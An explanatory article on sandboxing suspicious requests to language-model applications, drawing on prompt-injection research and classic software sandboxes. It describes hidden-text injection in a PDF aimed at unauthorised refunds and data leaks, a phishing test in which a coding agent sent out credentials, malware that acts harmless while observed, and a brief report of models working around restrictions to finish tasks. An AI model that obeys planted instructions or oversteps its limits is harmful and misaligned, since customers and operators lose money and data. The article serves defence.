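# Sandboxing suspicious requests in applications built on language models

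## What does it mean to sandbox a suspicious request?

Sandboxing a suspicious request means answering it with a more limited handler than usual. An application built on a language model, such as a support assistant or a coding tool, normally sends every request to a full handler, which is its usual model with whatever data, tools and credentials the job requires. If a request seems possibly hostile but not clearly enough to refuse, a sandboxed handler answers it with less data, less authority or a weaker model, so that an attack can do little harm and an honest sender still gets a reply. The term comes from software security, where a sandbox is an isolated environment for running unvetted programs.

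A furniture shop might have a support assistant that can look up orders, issue refunds, send email and run small calculations. A customer writes that her wardrobe arrived with a cracked door, asks for a partial refund, and attaches a carpenter's repair estimate as a PDF. The PDF also contains instructions, in white text on a white page, for the assistant to refund the whole order to a different card and email a list of recent buyers to an outside address. The customer, the carpenter, or whoever made the template the carpenter downloaded may have added this text, and the shop cannot tell from the file who did.

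Text of this kind does appear in practice. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security vendor Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless version, an algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth that existed only in the text a computer extracts from the PDF. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, solved the hidden question along with the rest. This is a milder test than the shop's, because solving an extra problem is much closer to the assigned work than sending a payment to a stranger's card.

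### How text turns into action

The application sends the model one long text that combines the developer's instructions (be polite, never refund more than the price paid), the customer's message, the text of the PDF, and any stored notes or earlier results that belong to the conversation.

The model can only produce more text, so it acts through tools, which are functions that the application runs for it. To look up the order, it writes out the name of the lookup tool and an order number in an agreed format. Ordinary program code reads that line, runs the lookup and appends the result. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the context at step $t$ as

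$$H_t = (s, t_u, a_{1:t-1}, o_{1:t-1}),$$

where $s$ is the developer's instructions, $t_u$ the user's task, and $a$ and $o$ all the earlier actions and their results. The loop ends when the model produces a step with no tool call. Because every earlier result stays in $H_t$, a hostile document that enters at one step is present at all the later ones. The assistant might open the estimate only to find the carpenter's price, and the hidden paragraph is still in the context when the time comes to fill in the refund.

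The model can't simply treat the estimate as information because of how the technology works, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database handles commands and stored data differently, so a programmer can keep the two apart for good. A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data in any of them.

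Developers use markers to show which text came from the system, the user or a tool, and training is supposed to teach the model that tool output carries no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how strongly those labels affect the way a model represents text internally. They wrapped identical web text in each label in turn and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifiers to real user messages relabelled as tool output. On average, the classifiers still gave that text a 76–88% probability of being the user's, depending on the model, and never more than a 20% probability of being a tool's. The models represented text more by how it sounded than by how it was labelled. The classifiers' ratings also predicted whether attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make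 an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command was rated least like user text and 70% of the time when it was rated most like it. The study covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

Some models resist attacks well. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark from the firm Gray Swan succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time after a hundred attempts in which the attacker adapted. A public support desk has to plan for the higher figure, because anyone can write in repeatedly.

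### Injection, jailbreaks and who is to blame

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if it arrives in the user's message and indirect if it arrives in content that the model reads, as with the PDF. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the model's own safety behaviour, typically to get an answer it would otherwise refuse to give. Willison (2024), the developer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept confusing the two. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, under which an attack is prompt injection only if it involves joining trusted and untrusted text.

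Researchers still use these terms inconsistently. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one term for both direct and indirect attacks. For a defender, the important distinction is the one He and colleagues draw between jailbreaks and indirect injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the task itself is harmful, so refusing it is enough. In an indirect injection, the user is honest and still needs help with her broken wardrobe, even if the assistant prevents the theft by stopping.

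Harm can come from a user who misuses the system through malice or carelessness, an outsider who attacks it through files, tools or the network, or a model that does something harmful nobody asked for. Anthropic sorts its own risks into these three categories. In the shop, the three would be a customer who wrote the white paragraph herself, a stranger who planted it in her carpenter's template, and an assistant that misreads an ordinary complaint and refunds the wrong order.

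The channel through which an attack arrives doesn't reliably show who is responsible for it. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work from a colleague. The prompt included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee pasted it into Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. This was direct injection because the user entered the prompt, but the user's only mistake was trusting an email.

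It also matters whose authority the assistant holds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the user of a personal email assistant has nothing to gain by attacking it, since it can do only what she can already do herself. A shop's assistant may hold authority over other people's orders, so a customer who tricks it can gain something she did not have before. In their case study of a furniture retailer's chatbot, they rate the customer's prompt as the main risk and text planted in the shop's own knowledge base as a low one. If customers can attach files, an outsider can also attack the assistant by planting text in those files.

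The sandboxed handler is a defence against hostile users and planted text. An application chooses which requests to sandbox by their content, their source or their sender's record. None of these reveals when a model will mishandle an innocent complaint, so the complaint goes to the full handler like any other. The sandbox's limits will also contain any error the model makes inside it, but that is a side benefit. The full handler needs limits too, because models can work around restrictions to finish a task, as Anthropic reports seeing in its own models.

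### Four things to do with the complaint

An application can serve a request in full, sandbox it, refuse it, or hold it for a person to review.

| Response | Honest sender | Hostile sender |
|---|---|---|
| Serve in full | Gets everything at once | Can try for every tool and record the full handler has |
| Sandbox | Gets a reply, perhaps without the refund | Can distort the reply, but gains only what the sandbox permits |
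| Refuse | Gets nothing and has to rephrase or give up | Loses one attempt and learns that it failed |
| Hold for review | Waits | Waits, and then has to fool a person |

David C suggests judging the risk of giving a suspicious request full service by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. An attacker could do little harm with a tool that looks up store opening hours, but a lot with tools that issue refunds or send email.

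Refusing suspicious requests hurts honest users badly, even though it looks like the cautious choice. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a comparison by He and colleagues of two defenses. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document it flags, while the team's own method trains the agent to ignore injected text and continue the task. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more than the team's method, but the agent it protected finished the user's real task only 16.19% of the time, compared with 58.10% for the trained agent. The comparison covers a single attack on a small model, and neither defense used a sandbox, so it shows how discarding content reduces task completion but not whether a restricted handler would recover the loss.

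For the furniture chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a cruder safeguard, a classifier that refuses any message it judges not to be about furniture. It will refuse some legitimate questions. It can also let an attack through, because it makes one decision for the whole message and an attacker can put malicious instructions inside a genuine question about sofas.

Human review is often less safe than it sounds. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each as the prompts piled up. The high approval rate proves little by itself, since most of those actions were presumably fine, and a shop's staff reading strangers' complaints may well be warier than a programmer watching her own agent. Still, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count reviewer fatigue as a safety risk in its own right, and a shop that holds every odd-looking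 attachment for review will soon have tired reviewers.

Sandboxing is worthwhile only if an honest customer can still do enough of what she came to do. A restricted assistant could confirm her order, explain the returns policy and write up her claim for staff, but it could not issue her refund. A false positive, meaning a harmless request that the classifier flags, would then delay the refund without disrupting the rest of the conversation.

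### Three things a sandbox can restrict

The most direct restriction is to limit what the model call can read, change or send, regardless of the text it is given. The shop's sandboxed handler might still be able to look up this customer's own orders, but not issue refunds or send email. Even if the white paragraph then hijacks the model completely, the model can't move any money. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state a strict version of this principle, which is that once a model has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action. David C relays a more practical version from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. More elaborate designs split the job between a quarantined model that reads the text and a privileged model that never sees it.

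A sandbox may instead restrict the code or commands that the model produces. If the shop's calculation tool runs short programs written by the model, a container or virtual machine keeps those programs away from the shop's servers. Willison uses the word in this sense in August 2026, when he advises developers to run unattended coding agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, with restricted network access and no credentials inside. This kind of sandbox does not restrict tools outside it, so the assistant can still call the refund function. It can also leak data through its answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that queries company databases and analyses the results in Python, and conclude that the code's output and charts can reveal the databases' contents even if the Python is sandboxed.

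The application can instead hand the request to a less capable model than the one requested. This makes sense when the answer itself could be dangerous, as with expert help for an attack. It does little for the shop, because a weaker model with the refund tool can still issue refunds and may be easier to fool. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, the small open model gpt-oss-20b complied in 26% of runs, compared with 0–2% for the other models they tried.

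Products called sandboxes often do only one of these jobs. The container in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, isolates the code the model runs, but the connectors through which the model reaches other services need separate controls. Anyone buying a sandbox for a support assistant should ask whether it removes the assistant's access to the refund tool.

### Where the idea came from

The phrase goes back at least to 19 April 2023, when Rickard (2023), in *Sandbox Your Prompts*, argued that filters would fail because the same content can be disguised in endless ways in a model's input or output, for example by asking for it to be rewritten in the style of Shakespeare. He proposed a "sandboxed prompt context", in which the developer decides which files, tools, credentials and parts of the network the model can reach. The limits apply to the software around the model, not to the model. A database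 connection string, for instance, should never enter the prompt. The post sketches the idea in a few paragraphs, without an implementation or test.

Others had similar ideas. In *Recommendations to help mitigate prompt injection*, published in December 2023, Willison told developers to "limit the blast radius". In April 2024, *GoEX* called this "damage confinement" and gave the example of a user who lets a model read email but not send it. The paper also proposed replacing real credentials with dummy ones and running generated code in containers.

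These proposals mostly set limits based on the task or the presence of outside text, regardless of how innocent the request looks. *PrimeGuard* (2024) does sort requests by risk, and its prompts use the word "SANDBOX", but only to label the user's text, with a note that the system's instructions take priority. The label doesn't restrict access to tools. No single paper seems to have introduced the combined approach, in which an application first identifies suspicious requests and then restricts what they can reach.

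## What did software security learn from running untrusted code?

Long before language models, programmers needed to run code they didn't trust, such as an add-on from another company or a program downloaded with a web page. Between the 1970s and the 2000s, they worked out a few principles and built sandboxes fast enough for everyday use. A sandboxed handler can borrow much, but not all, of this work, because the designs relied on properties of ordinary programs that a language model lacks.

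### Least privilege, confinement and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) listed eight principles for protecting data on shared machines. The best known is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the privileges its job requires. The furniture shop's assistant needs to read the order it is discussing but not the list of recent buyers, so it gets access only to that order. An attacker who takes over the assistant then can't email the list to anyone.

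Complete mediation means checking authority at every access to every object. A shop that follows this principle checks the customer's authority at each lookup, including any that a hidden paragraph prompts later in the conversation, instead of only checking who the customer is when the chat begins. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing an earlier check's result to save time, since someone's authority may have changed in the meantime.

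Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to start from no access and list what they permit, rather than allow everything and list what they forbid. A mistake in a list of permissions usually stops a legitimate user from doing something, and the user complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets an attacker in and may go unnoticed. This is the argument for an allowlist, which names the only destinations, commands or tools that a program may use. Testers had broken into every general-purpose system they tried, and Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not as absolute rules.

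Access checks don't stop a program from passing on data it received legitimately. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a borrowed program on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone but its caller. Suppose a firm runs an outside company's payroll program on its staff's salaries and blocks the program from sending messages. The program can still encode a salary in the last digits of its invoice, where the outside company can read it.

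Lampson called the invoice a legitimate channel, since its owner has to see it. Information can also escape through storage, such as a temporary file that someone else can open. He used the term covert channel only for things that nobody meant to carry information. A program might alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while an accomplice on the same computer detects the pattern from how fast his own program runs.

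Cutting the program off from everything else would stop the leaks, but Lampson considered this impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed that a confined program should keep no memory between calls, and that any untrusted program it calls should be confined too. The caller should also determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels or, with less effort, accept some leakage and limit its rate. The rule about memory applies to assistants too. If a sandboxed handler can save notes that the full handler reads in later conversations, a suspicious request can influence the full handler through those notes.

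In 1988, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described a different problem, which he had encountered at a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, which also contained the billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. The compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy's colleagues added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a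 capability for his output file, and could not give it one for the billing file because he wouldn't have one.

The shop's assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because it takes order numbers from customers and looks them up with the shop's authority. If the lookup tool accepts any order number, a customer can supply a stranger's. If the application has already restricted the tool to this customer's orders, the tool works like a capability, because the model can't use it to reach anyone else's orders, whatever number it writes.

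### Four sandboxes

Software fault isolation confines part of a program by rewriting its instructions. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) addresses programs like the POSTGRES database, which let users add their own code. A faulty add-on can corrupt the database if the two share memory. Running each add-on as a separate process prevents this, but on one of the paper's test machines a round trip between two processes took about 205 microseconds, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary function call.

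Their method keeps the add-on in the same memory and controls the addresses it can use. All the addresses in a block of memory begin with the same bits, and the add-on gets one block for its code and another for its data. The compiler finds each instruction that writes or jumps to an address it can't check in advance. In front of that instruction it inserts two more, which together calculate

$$a' = (a \mathbin{\&} m) \mathbin{|} s.$$

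Here $a$ is the address the add-on was going to use, $m$ clears its leading bits, and $s$ fills in the leading bits of the add-on's own block. In decimal, if the add-on owns every address that starts with 7 and tries to write to 2415, it writes to 7415 instead. The inserted instructions keep their result in a register that no other code may use, so an add-on can't escape by jumping past the first of them. When the program loads the add-on, a verifier checks that the protection is in place. Requests to the operating system go through trusted code that decides whether each one is safe.

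This slowed programs by about 4% on average, but it left the add-on free to read the rest of the program's memory. Confining reads as well raised the slowdown to about 22% on one test machine and 18% on the other. Confining only writes suited a database whose owner feared corruption, but it would not help a shop whose main worry is someone reading its list of buyers. In both versions, a stray write lands in the add-on's own memory, so nobody has to work out whether it was an attack or a bug. *Segue & ColorGuard* (Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2022) explains that WebAssembly, which browsers use to run compiled code from web pages, belongs to the same family of techniques.

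Janus, the sandbox described in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996), confined whole programs without altering them. Browsers in the 1990s passed many downloaded documents to separate viewers, and Goldberg and his colleagues worried that a hostile document could take over the viewer. One viewer, ghostscript, had more than 60,000 lines of code. The PostScript files it displayed were themselves programs, written in a language that could open other files on the user's computer.

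A program can do calculations on its own, but to open a file, contact another computer or start another program, it must send the operating system a request known as a system call. Janus starts the viewer in a temporary directory and has the operating system pause it at each system call that could do harm. A separate process then compares the call and its details, such as the name of the file, with a written policy. The call fails unless a rule in the policy permits it. Some viewers keep retrying a failed call, so Janus shuts down any viewer that makes the same forbidden call 100 times in a row.

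Under the sample policy, a viewer could use files in its own directory, read a few shared ones, and connect to the user's screen through a proxy that kept it away from other windows. All five viewers that Goldberg and colleagues tried worked under these limits, and the two they timed ran at about normal speed. Janus was about 2,100 lines of code. The researchers ran only simple security checks and invited others to look for flaws, so the paper is better evidence that Janus was practical than that it was secure. They also conceded that Janus suited programs with modest needs. A browser, which manages its own files and needs access to the whole network, would be much harder to confine.

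A login server doesn't fit a fixed policy either, because what it may do depends on whether the user has proved who she is. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) dealt with this by splitting OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, into two parts. Until then, the process handling each connection had full control of the machine until the connection ended, so a single bug could give a stranger the same control.

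In the new design, a privileged process called the monitor starts an unprivileged child for each connection. Before reading anything the client sends, the child confines itself to an empty directory where it can't create files and switches to a user identity that nothing else uses. It must request any privileged operation from the monitor, which has a table of the requests it accepts at each stage. Before login, for example, the child may request the signature that proves the server's identity once, but it never receives the signing key. If the child makes a request that isn't in the table, the monitor shuts down. After a successful login, the child passes its state to the monitor and exits, and the monitor starts a new child with that user's own privileges.

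According to Provos and colleagues, the split limited the damage from known bugs in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some that nobody had discovered when the split was written. This is good evidence for the approach, since a defence designed around known attacks would probably have missed those bugs. An attacker who controls the child can still make any request in the table, so a careless entry would undo the protection. A shop could follow the same pattern with a payment service that holds the credentials and allows refunds only to the original card and for no more than the price paid.

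*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis) describes how the open-source browser behind Google Chrome divides its work between a rendering engine and a browser kernel. The rendering engine reads the page, runs its scripts and works out what to draw, all in a sandbox with few privileges. The browser kernel deals with the operating system on the engine's behalf. For example, when a page requests a file to upload, the kernel shows the user a file picker and gives the engine only the file the user chooses.

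To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues reviewed disclosed browser vulnerabilities. Of the 54 that let an attacker run any code they chose, 38 were in the rendering engine, so the design would have contained about 70% of them. The engine had another 49 less severe vulnerabilities, which the design wasn't meant to stop. In a blog post about the paper, Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) cautioned that the number of vulnerabilities is an imperfect measure of security. A contained attack could also still do harm, because the attacker could ask the kernel for anything the engine was allowed to have.

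*Chrome's Security Architecture* explains that the 2008 design protected the user's computer from websites but didn't protect websites from one another. If a page at attacker.com took over the rendering engine, it could request bank.com's data, and the browser kernel would supply it because it had no way to identify which site the request came from. Chrome's Site Isolation project later addressed this by giving different sites separate processes. Reis, who led the project, described it in a 2019 lecture, *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre*. A shop could leave the same gap if it protected its servers from the model but let every conversation look up any customer's data.

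### Java applets

A sandbox's trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the sandbox to be secure. The sandbox for Java applets, small programs that browsers downloaded and ran as part of a web page, had an unusually large one. Java confined applets mainly with its own software, which had to verify an applet's code before running it, keep code from different sources apart, and check each call to a sensitive function. All of this happened inside the same runtime that ran the applet, alongside a large library of ordinary functions. A mistake in any of these parts could let an applet escape the sandbox.

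In 1996, Goldberg and colleagues reported that a series of bugs had begun to shake confidence in Java's security. They considered its protection much more complicated than that of Janus and too closely tied to the rest of Java. Brewer (1998), a member of the Janus team, argued in the lecture notes *Secure Environment Java Security* that developers should keep security code separate from application code, because application code will always have bugs and any bug in security code is a security hole.

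Goldberg and colleagues were presenting a rival design, and Java was designed to do more than Janus, including running the same program on any kind of computer. Still, Java's complexity was a real difficulty, and attempts to improve its security could add to it. Netscape and Microsoft, for example, had their browsers check the chain of code that led to a sensitive operation before allowing it. This helped with Hardy's problem because a trusted function could no longer lend its authority to an applet by accident, but it added another mechanism to the runtime that had to be implemented correctly.

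The Janus team suggested running applets inside Janus, so that an attacker who got past Java's checks would still face the operating system's checks. Chrome uses this arrangement for scripts on web pages. The scripts run inside a JavaScript engine with its own protections, and the engine runs inside the renderer's sandbox.

### Opening doubtful attachments

These sandboxes isolated code whether or not anyone suspected a particular file or program. Mail systems come closer to sandboxing on suspicion. Many of them open a doubtful attachment in an isolated virtual machine before delivering it, because it may be hostile but the recipient may also need it. Security companies call this practice detonation. The systems watch for signs of an attack, such as a document that launches another program or contacts an unfamiliar server, and then deliver the file or block it. The check can delay the mail,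 so Microsoft's service has an option to deliver the text of the message immediately and add the attachment afterward.

Since 2010, Microsoft Office has opened downloaded files in Protected View, a read-only mode that runs in a restricted process. The user can read the file immediately. To edit it, she clicks a button that also removes the restriction. Attackers exploit this button, often by beginning a document with an official-looking notice that the contents won't display until the reader clicks it.

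Malware authors have learned to get malware through detonation by hiding its malicious behavior during the test. Some malware checks for traces of a virtual machine and does nothing if it finds them. Other malware sleeps until the test is likely to be over, or waits until someone moves the mouse or scrolls down the page. Attackers can also put the file in an encrypted archive and write the password in the email, where a person will find it but an automated system may not.

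Defenders responded by making the test look more like real use. They skip long pauses, simulate mouse movements, and fill the test machine with plausible documents. Some use physical computers instead of virtual ones. Others run the same file in several environments and compare the results, or force the program down branches it would normally avoid. These methods make evasion harder, but a file that does nothing suspicious during a ten-minute test might still attack a different machine the following week.

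A hostile document that acts harmless while observed is much less of a problem for Protected View, because Office uses the view to restrict the document, not to judge whether it is safe. If the document does nothing because it is restricted, the restrictions have worked.

The shop should use its sandboxed handler in the same way. Whoever hid the white paragraph in the carpenter's estimate could have told the assistant to act only if it had a refund tool. The sandboxed handler has no such tool, so it would discuss the cracked door and show no sign of an attack. If the shop concluded that the request was innocent and sent the same PDF to the full handler, that handler might pay the refund. The shop should instead decide whether to refund a customer by having someone check her order and her claim.

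### What carries over to language models

Barriers around processes, files and networks work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the code inside them. Keeping credentials away from the component that reads hostile input, as OpenSSH does, works equally well when that component is a model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) matches each of 11 attacks on AI agents to the classic security principles it violated, including least privilege and complete mediation. The paper concludes that training a model to resist attacks is worthwhile but rarely enough, and that the surrounding system also needs fixed rules.

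Software security methods don't transfer completely to language models. A processor can mark an area of memory as data and will then never run anything stored there. A language model has no such boundary between data and instructions, so training can only lower the chance that it follows a planted command.

The developer also cannot simply ban instructions that come from outside, because an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. In another example, from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a software issue, and the agent finds that the issue depends on a second one and usefully summarises both. They compare this to programs that load extra code while running, as browsers do with the scripts on a page. But a browser can apply rules based on the address a script came from, whereas the source of an instruction in a model's context is hard to establish.

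The missing boundary between instructions and data weakens a sandbox less than it weakens a filter. Janus could confine a PostScript viewer without working out which parts of a file were instructions, because it restricted what the viewer could do whatever the file contained. A shop can confine a language model in the same way if it enforces the limits in ordinary code outside the model. A second model that reads the same hostile text can't simply fill the role of OpenSSH's monitor, because the text may take over both models.

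It is also difficult to decide in advance what an agent should be allowed to do. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and others can examine its code to check that list. An agent works out its steps only after it receives a task. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but it has already read text from the page that could influence any model choosing them. Clearing the context first would be safer, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

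Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe the same difficulty with coding agents. Installing a software package requires network access, but the tests that follow shouldn't have it. Their sandbox lets the surrounding application withdraw permissions when it detects that the agent has moved to the next step. Wang works for the company behind Sandlock. The paper's evaluation, which they call preliminary, measures speed and not resistance to attack.

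A sandboxing policy is easier to write for a support desk than for a general-purpose agent. Customers ask about orders, deliveries, returns and refunds, and the shop knows which tools each requires. It can write the policy in advance, much as the Janus team did for document viewers, and accept that a person will have to handle some unusual requests.

The harder problem for the shop is that the assistant's main output is text, and people act on it. Goldberg and colleagues wanted to limit the damage from a hijacked document viewer to its own window and temporary files, which is a good result for a viewer. But a support assistant's window is where the customer reads her reply, so a hijacked assistant with no tools can still tell her to pay a collection fee on the attacker's website. If the assistant also writes up claims for staff, it can mislead the employee who approves refunds. If the full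 handler reads the write-up instead, the planted instructions may reach the tools that the sandbox withheld. Lampson's rule that a confined program may pass its data only to trusted or equally confined programs applies here, although he was concerned with leaked secrets and the shop also has to worry about planted instructions.

Wang and Zheng acknowledge that confining a single process can't stop every attack. A legitimate step often needs private data, outside text and a way to communicate, and an attacker can exploit that combination without escaping the sandbox. They suggest splitting the task so that a stage without network access reads the outside text and never passes it to the stage that has network access.

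The shop can also restrict the output. Lampson's remedy for the invoice that could leak data was to have the customer work out its contents in advance. Similarly, the shop could have its sandboxed handler choose from replies that staff have already written. A hijacked model would then have little room to deceive the customer or leak data, but the handler couldn't answer questions that staff hadn't foreseen.

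## How does an application decide which requests to sandbox?

A request's content, its source and its sender's record can support different decisions. For the wardrobe complaint, a classifier might flag the request because of the white paragraph in the PDF. A rule about sources would sandbox it because the customer attached a stranger's file, whatever the file contained. Her record of buying from the shop for years without trouble would count in her favour.

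### Content, source and record

A content classifier scores the text, usually between 0 and 1, and the application flags anything above a threshold. Most classifiers are small models trained on examples of attacks and of ordinary text. Most traffic goes unflagged, but an attacker controls the text being scored and can keep rewriting it to try to get below the threshold.

A provenance rule treats anything from outside the application as untrusted, regardless of its wording. When the application's own code attaches a PDF to a request, the file's source is already known, so applying the rule doesn't require a classifier. Rewording an attack doesn't get it past the rule, because its origin stays the same. But the rule also sandboxes every honest repair estimate and every photo of a scratched table. At a public support desk, the customer's own message also comes from outside, so the strictest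 version would sandbox everything. A narrower version might cover only files and links, but it would miss an attack that a customer types herself.

Text can also lose its label when someone copies it elsewhere. After the phishing exercise in which an employee pasted a hostile prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic staff shared the prompt on the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. A rule that treated internal sources as trusted would have let the prompt through. A rule that treated the user as trusted would have failed in the exercise itself. Anthropic concluded that a classifier would have found nothing anomalous either, because the user had apparently asked for every step.

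An application can decide what a classifier reads based on where the text came from. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks many of the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, so text from a hostile web page can't reach it directly. Without those results, the classifier also can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a search result or made it up.

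The sender's record is most useful against attackers who keep trying. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred. Repetition alone could account for this rise, since a hundred independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time. Ten attempts would succeed at least once about 1% of the time, so it helps to cut an attacker off early. Similarly, auto mode stops the agent and turns to a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, within a session.

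But a new customer has no record, and an attacker can open new accounts. The record also describes the wrong person when an honest customer passes on someone else's file.

### Most flags are wrong

Suppose the shop receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are hostile. Its classifier flags 90% of the hostile requests and 1% of the harmless ones. That makes 900 hostile requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. The 100 hostile requests it misses go to the full handler.

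Most of the flags are wrong because harmless requests outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer intrusion detection systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that their false-alarm rate was what limited their performance. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) uses the same rates to show that if a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless interactions instead of 1%, about 47% of its flags would be right.

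AUROC, a common measure of classifiers, hides how many false alerts they produce when attacks are rare. It is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a classifier with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of the agents' runs contained attacks, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. About 12% of its alerts were correct when all the harmless runs were ordinary, but only 4% were correct when all of them were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks.

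The same arithmetic applies to a sender's record of flags. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead. In the shop's case, a sender with one flag has about an 8% chance of being hostile. A second flag would raise that to 89% if the classifier's mistakes were independent, but they won't be. A customer who works in fraud prevention may set off the classifier whenever she mentions her job, so her tenth flag would add little evidence to her first.

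### Where to draw the lines

Whether an 8% chance of an attack justifies doing anything depends on what the shop does next. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is hostile, $L$ the harm a hostile request does in the full handler, and $l$ the harm it can still do in the sandbox. Sandboxing an honest customer costs $c$, and refusing her costs $R$. If refused attacks do no harm and honest customers lose nothing in the full handler, the expected costs are

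$$\text{full service: } pL, \qquad \text{sandbox: } pl + (1-p)c, \qquad \text{refusal: } (1-p)R.$$

Sandboxing costs less than full service when $pl + (1-p)c < pL$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{c}{c + L - l}.$$

Refusal costs less than sandboxing when $(1-p)R < pl + (1-p)c$, or

$$p > \frac{R - c}{R - c + l}.$$

For example, if $L = 100$, $l = 5$, $c = 1$ and $R = 10$, the shop should sandbox a request once the chance that it is hostile passes about 1%, and refuse it above about 64%. Without a sandbox, the shop should refuse a request once that chance passes $R/(R+L)$, or about 9%.

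A flagged request, at about 8%, falls just below that 9%. A shop that could only serve or refuse requests would therefore do better to ignore its classifier, but a shop with a sandbox can still use the flags. The costs over the million requests are as follows.

| Policy | Harm from hostile requests | Cost to honest customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve everything in full | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
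| Refuse flagged requests | 10,000 | 99,900 | 109,900 |
| Sandbox flagged requests | 14,500 | 9,990 | 24,490 |
| Sandbox everything | 5,000 | 999,000 | 1,004,000 |

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on $l$ being small. If a hostile request could still do 50 units of harm in the sandbox, refusal would become the better choice at about 15%. At 90 units, the sandbox would have no use at any probability. In general, there is a range in which sandboxing is best only if

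$$\frac{c}{R} + \frac{l}{L} < 1,$$

so the share of refusal's cost that the sandbox still imposes on honest customers, plus the share of the harm it still allows, must come to less than one. A "sandbox" that kept the refund tool would probably fail this test.

The harm $L$ also varies between requests. If a request could reach only a tool that looks up opening hours, $L$ might be 2 and $l$ might be 1, and sandboxing would be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack were at least 50%. The shop should set its threshold according to the tools a request could reach. *Evaluating Deception* adds that checking only high-value decisions can raise the share of flags that are correct, because attacks may be more common among those decisions.

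Some evidence suggests that honest users mind a limited answer less than a refusal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people rate a chatbot's answers to requests with an assigned motive, either harmless or malicious. Answers that gave general information without usable detail drew less than half the negative reactions that flat refusals did. People still liked full answers best, so $c$ isn't zero. They were also judging prepared answers in an imagined situation, and a customer waiting for her money may be less forgiving.

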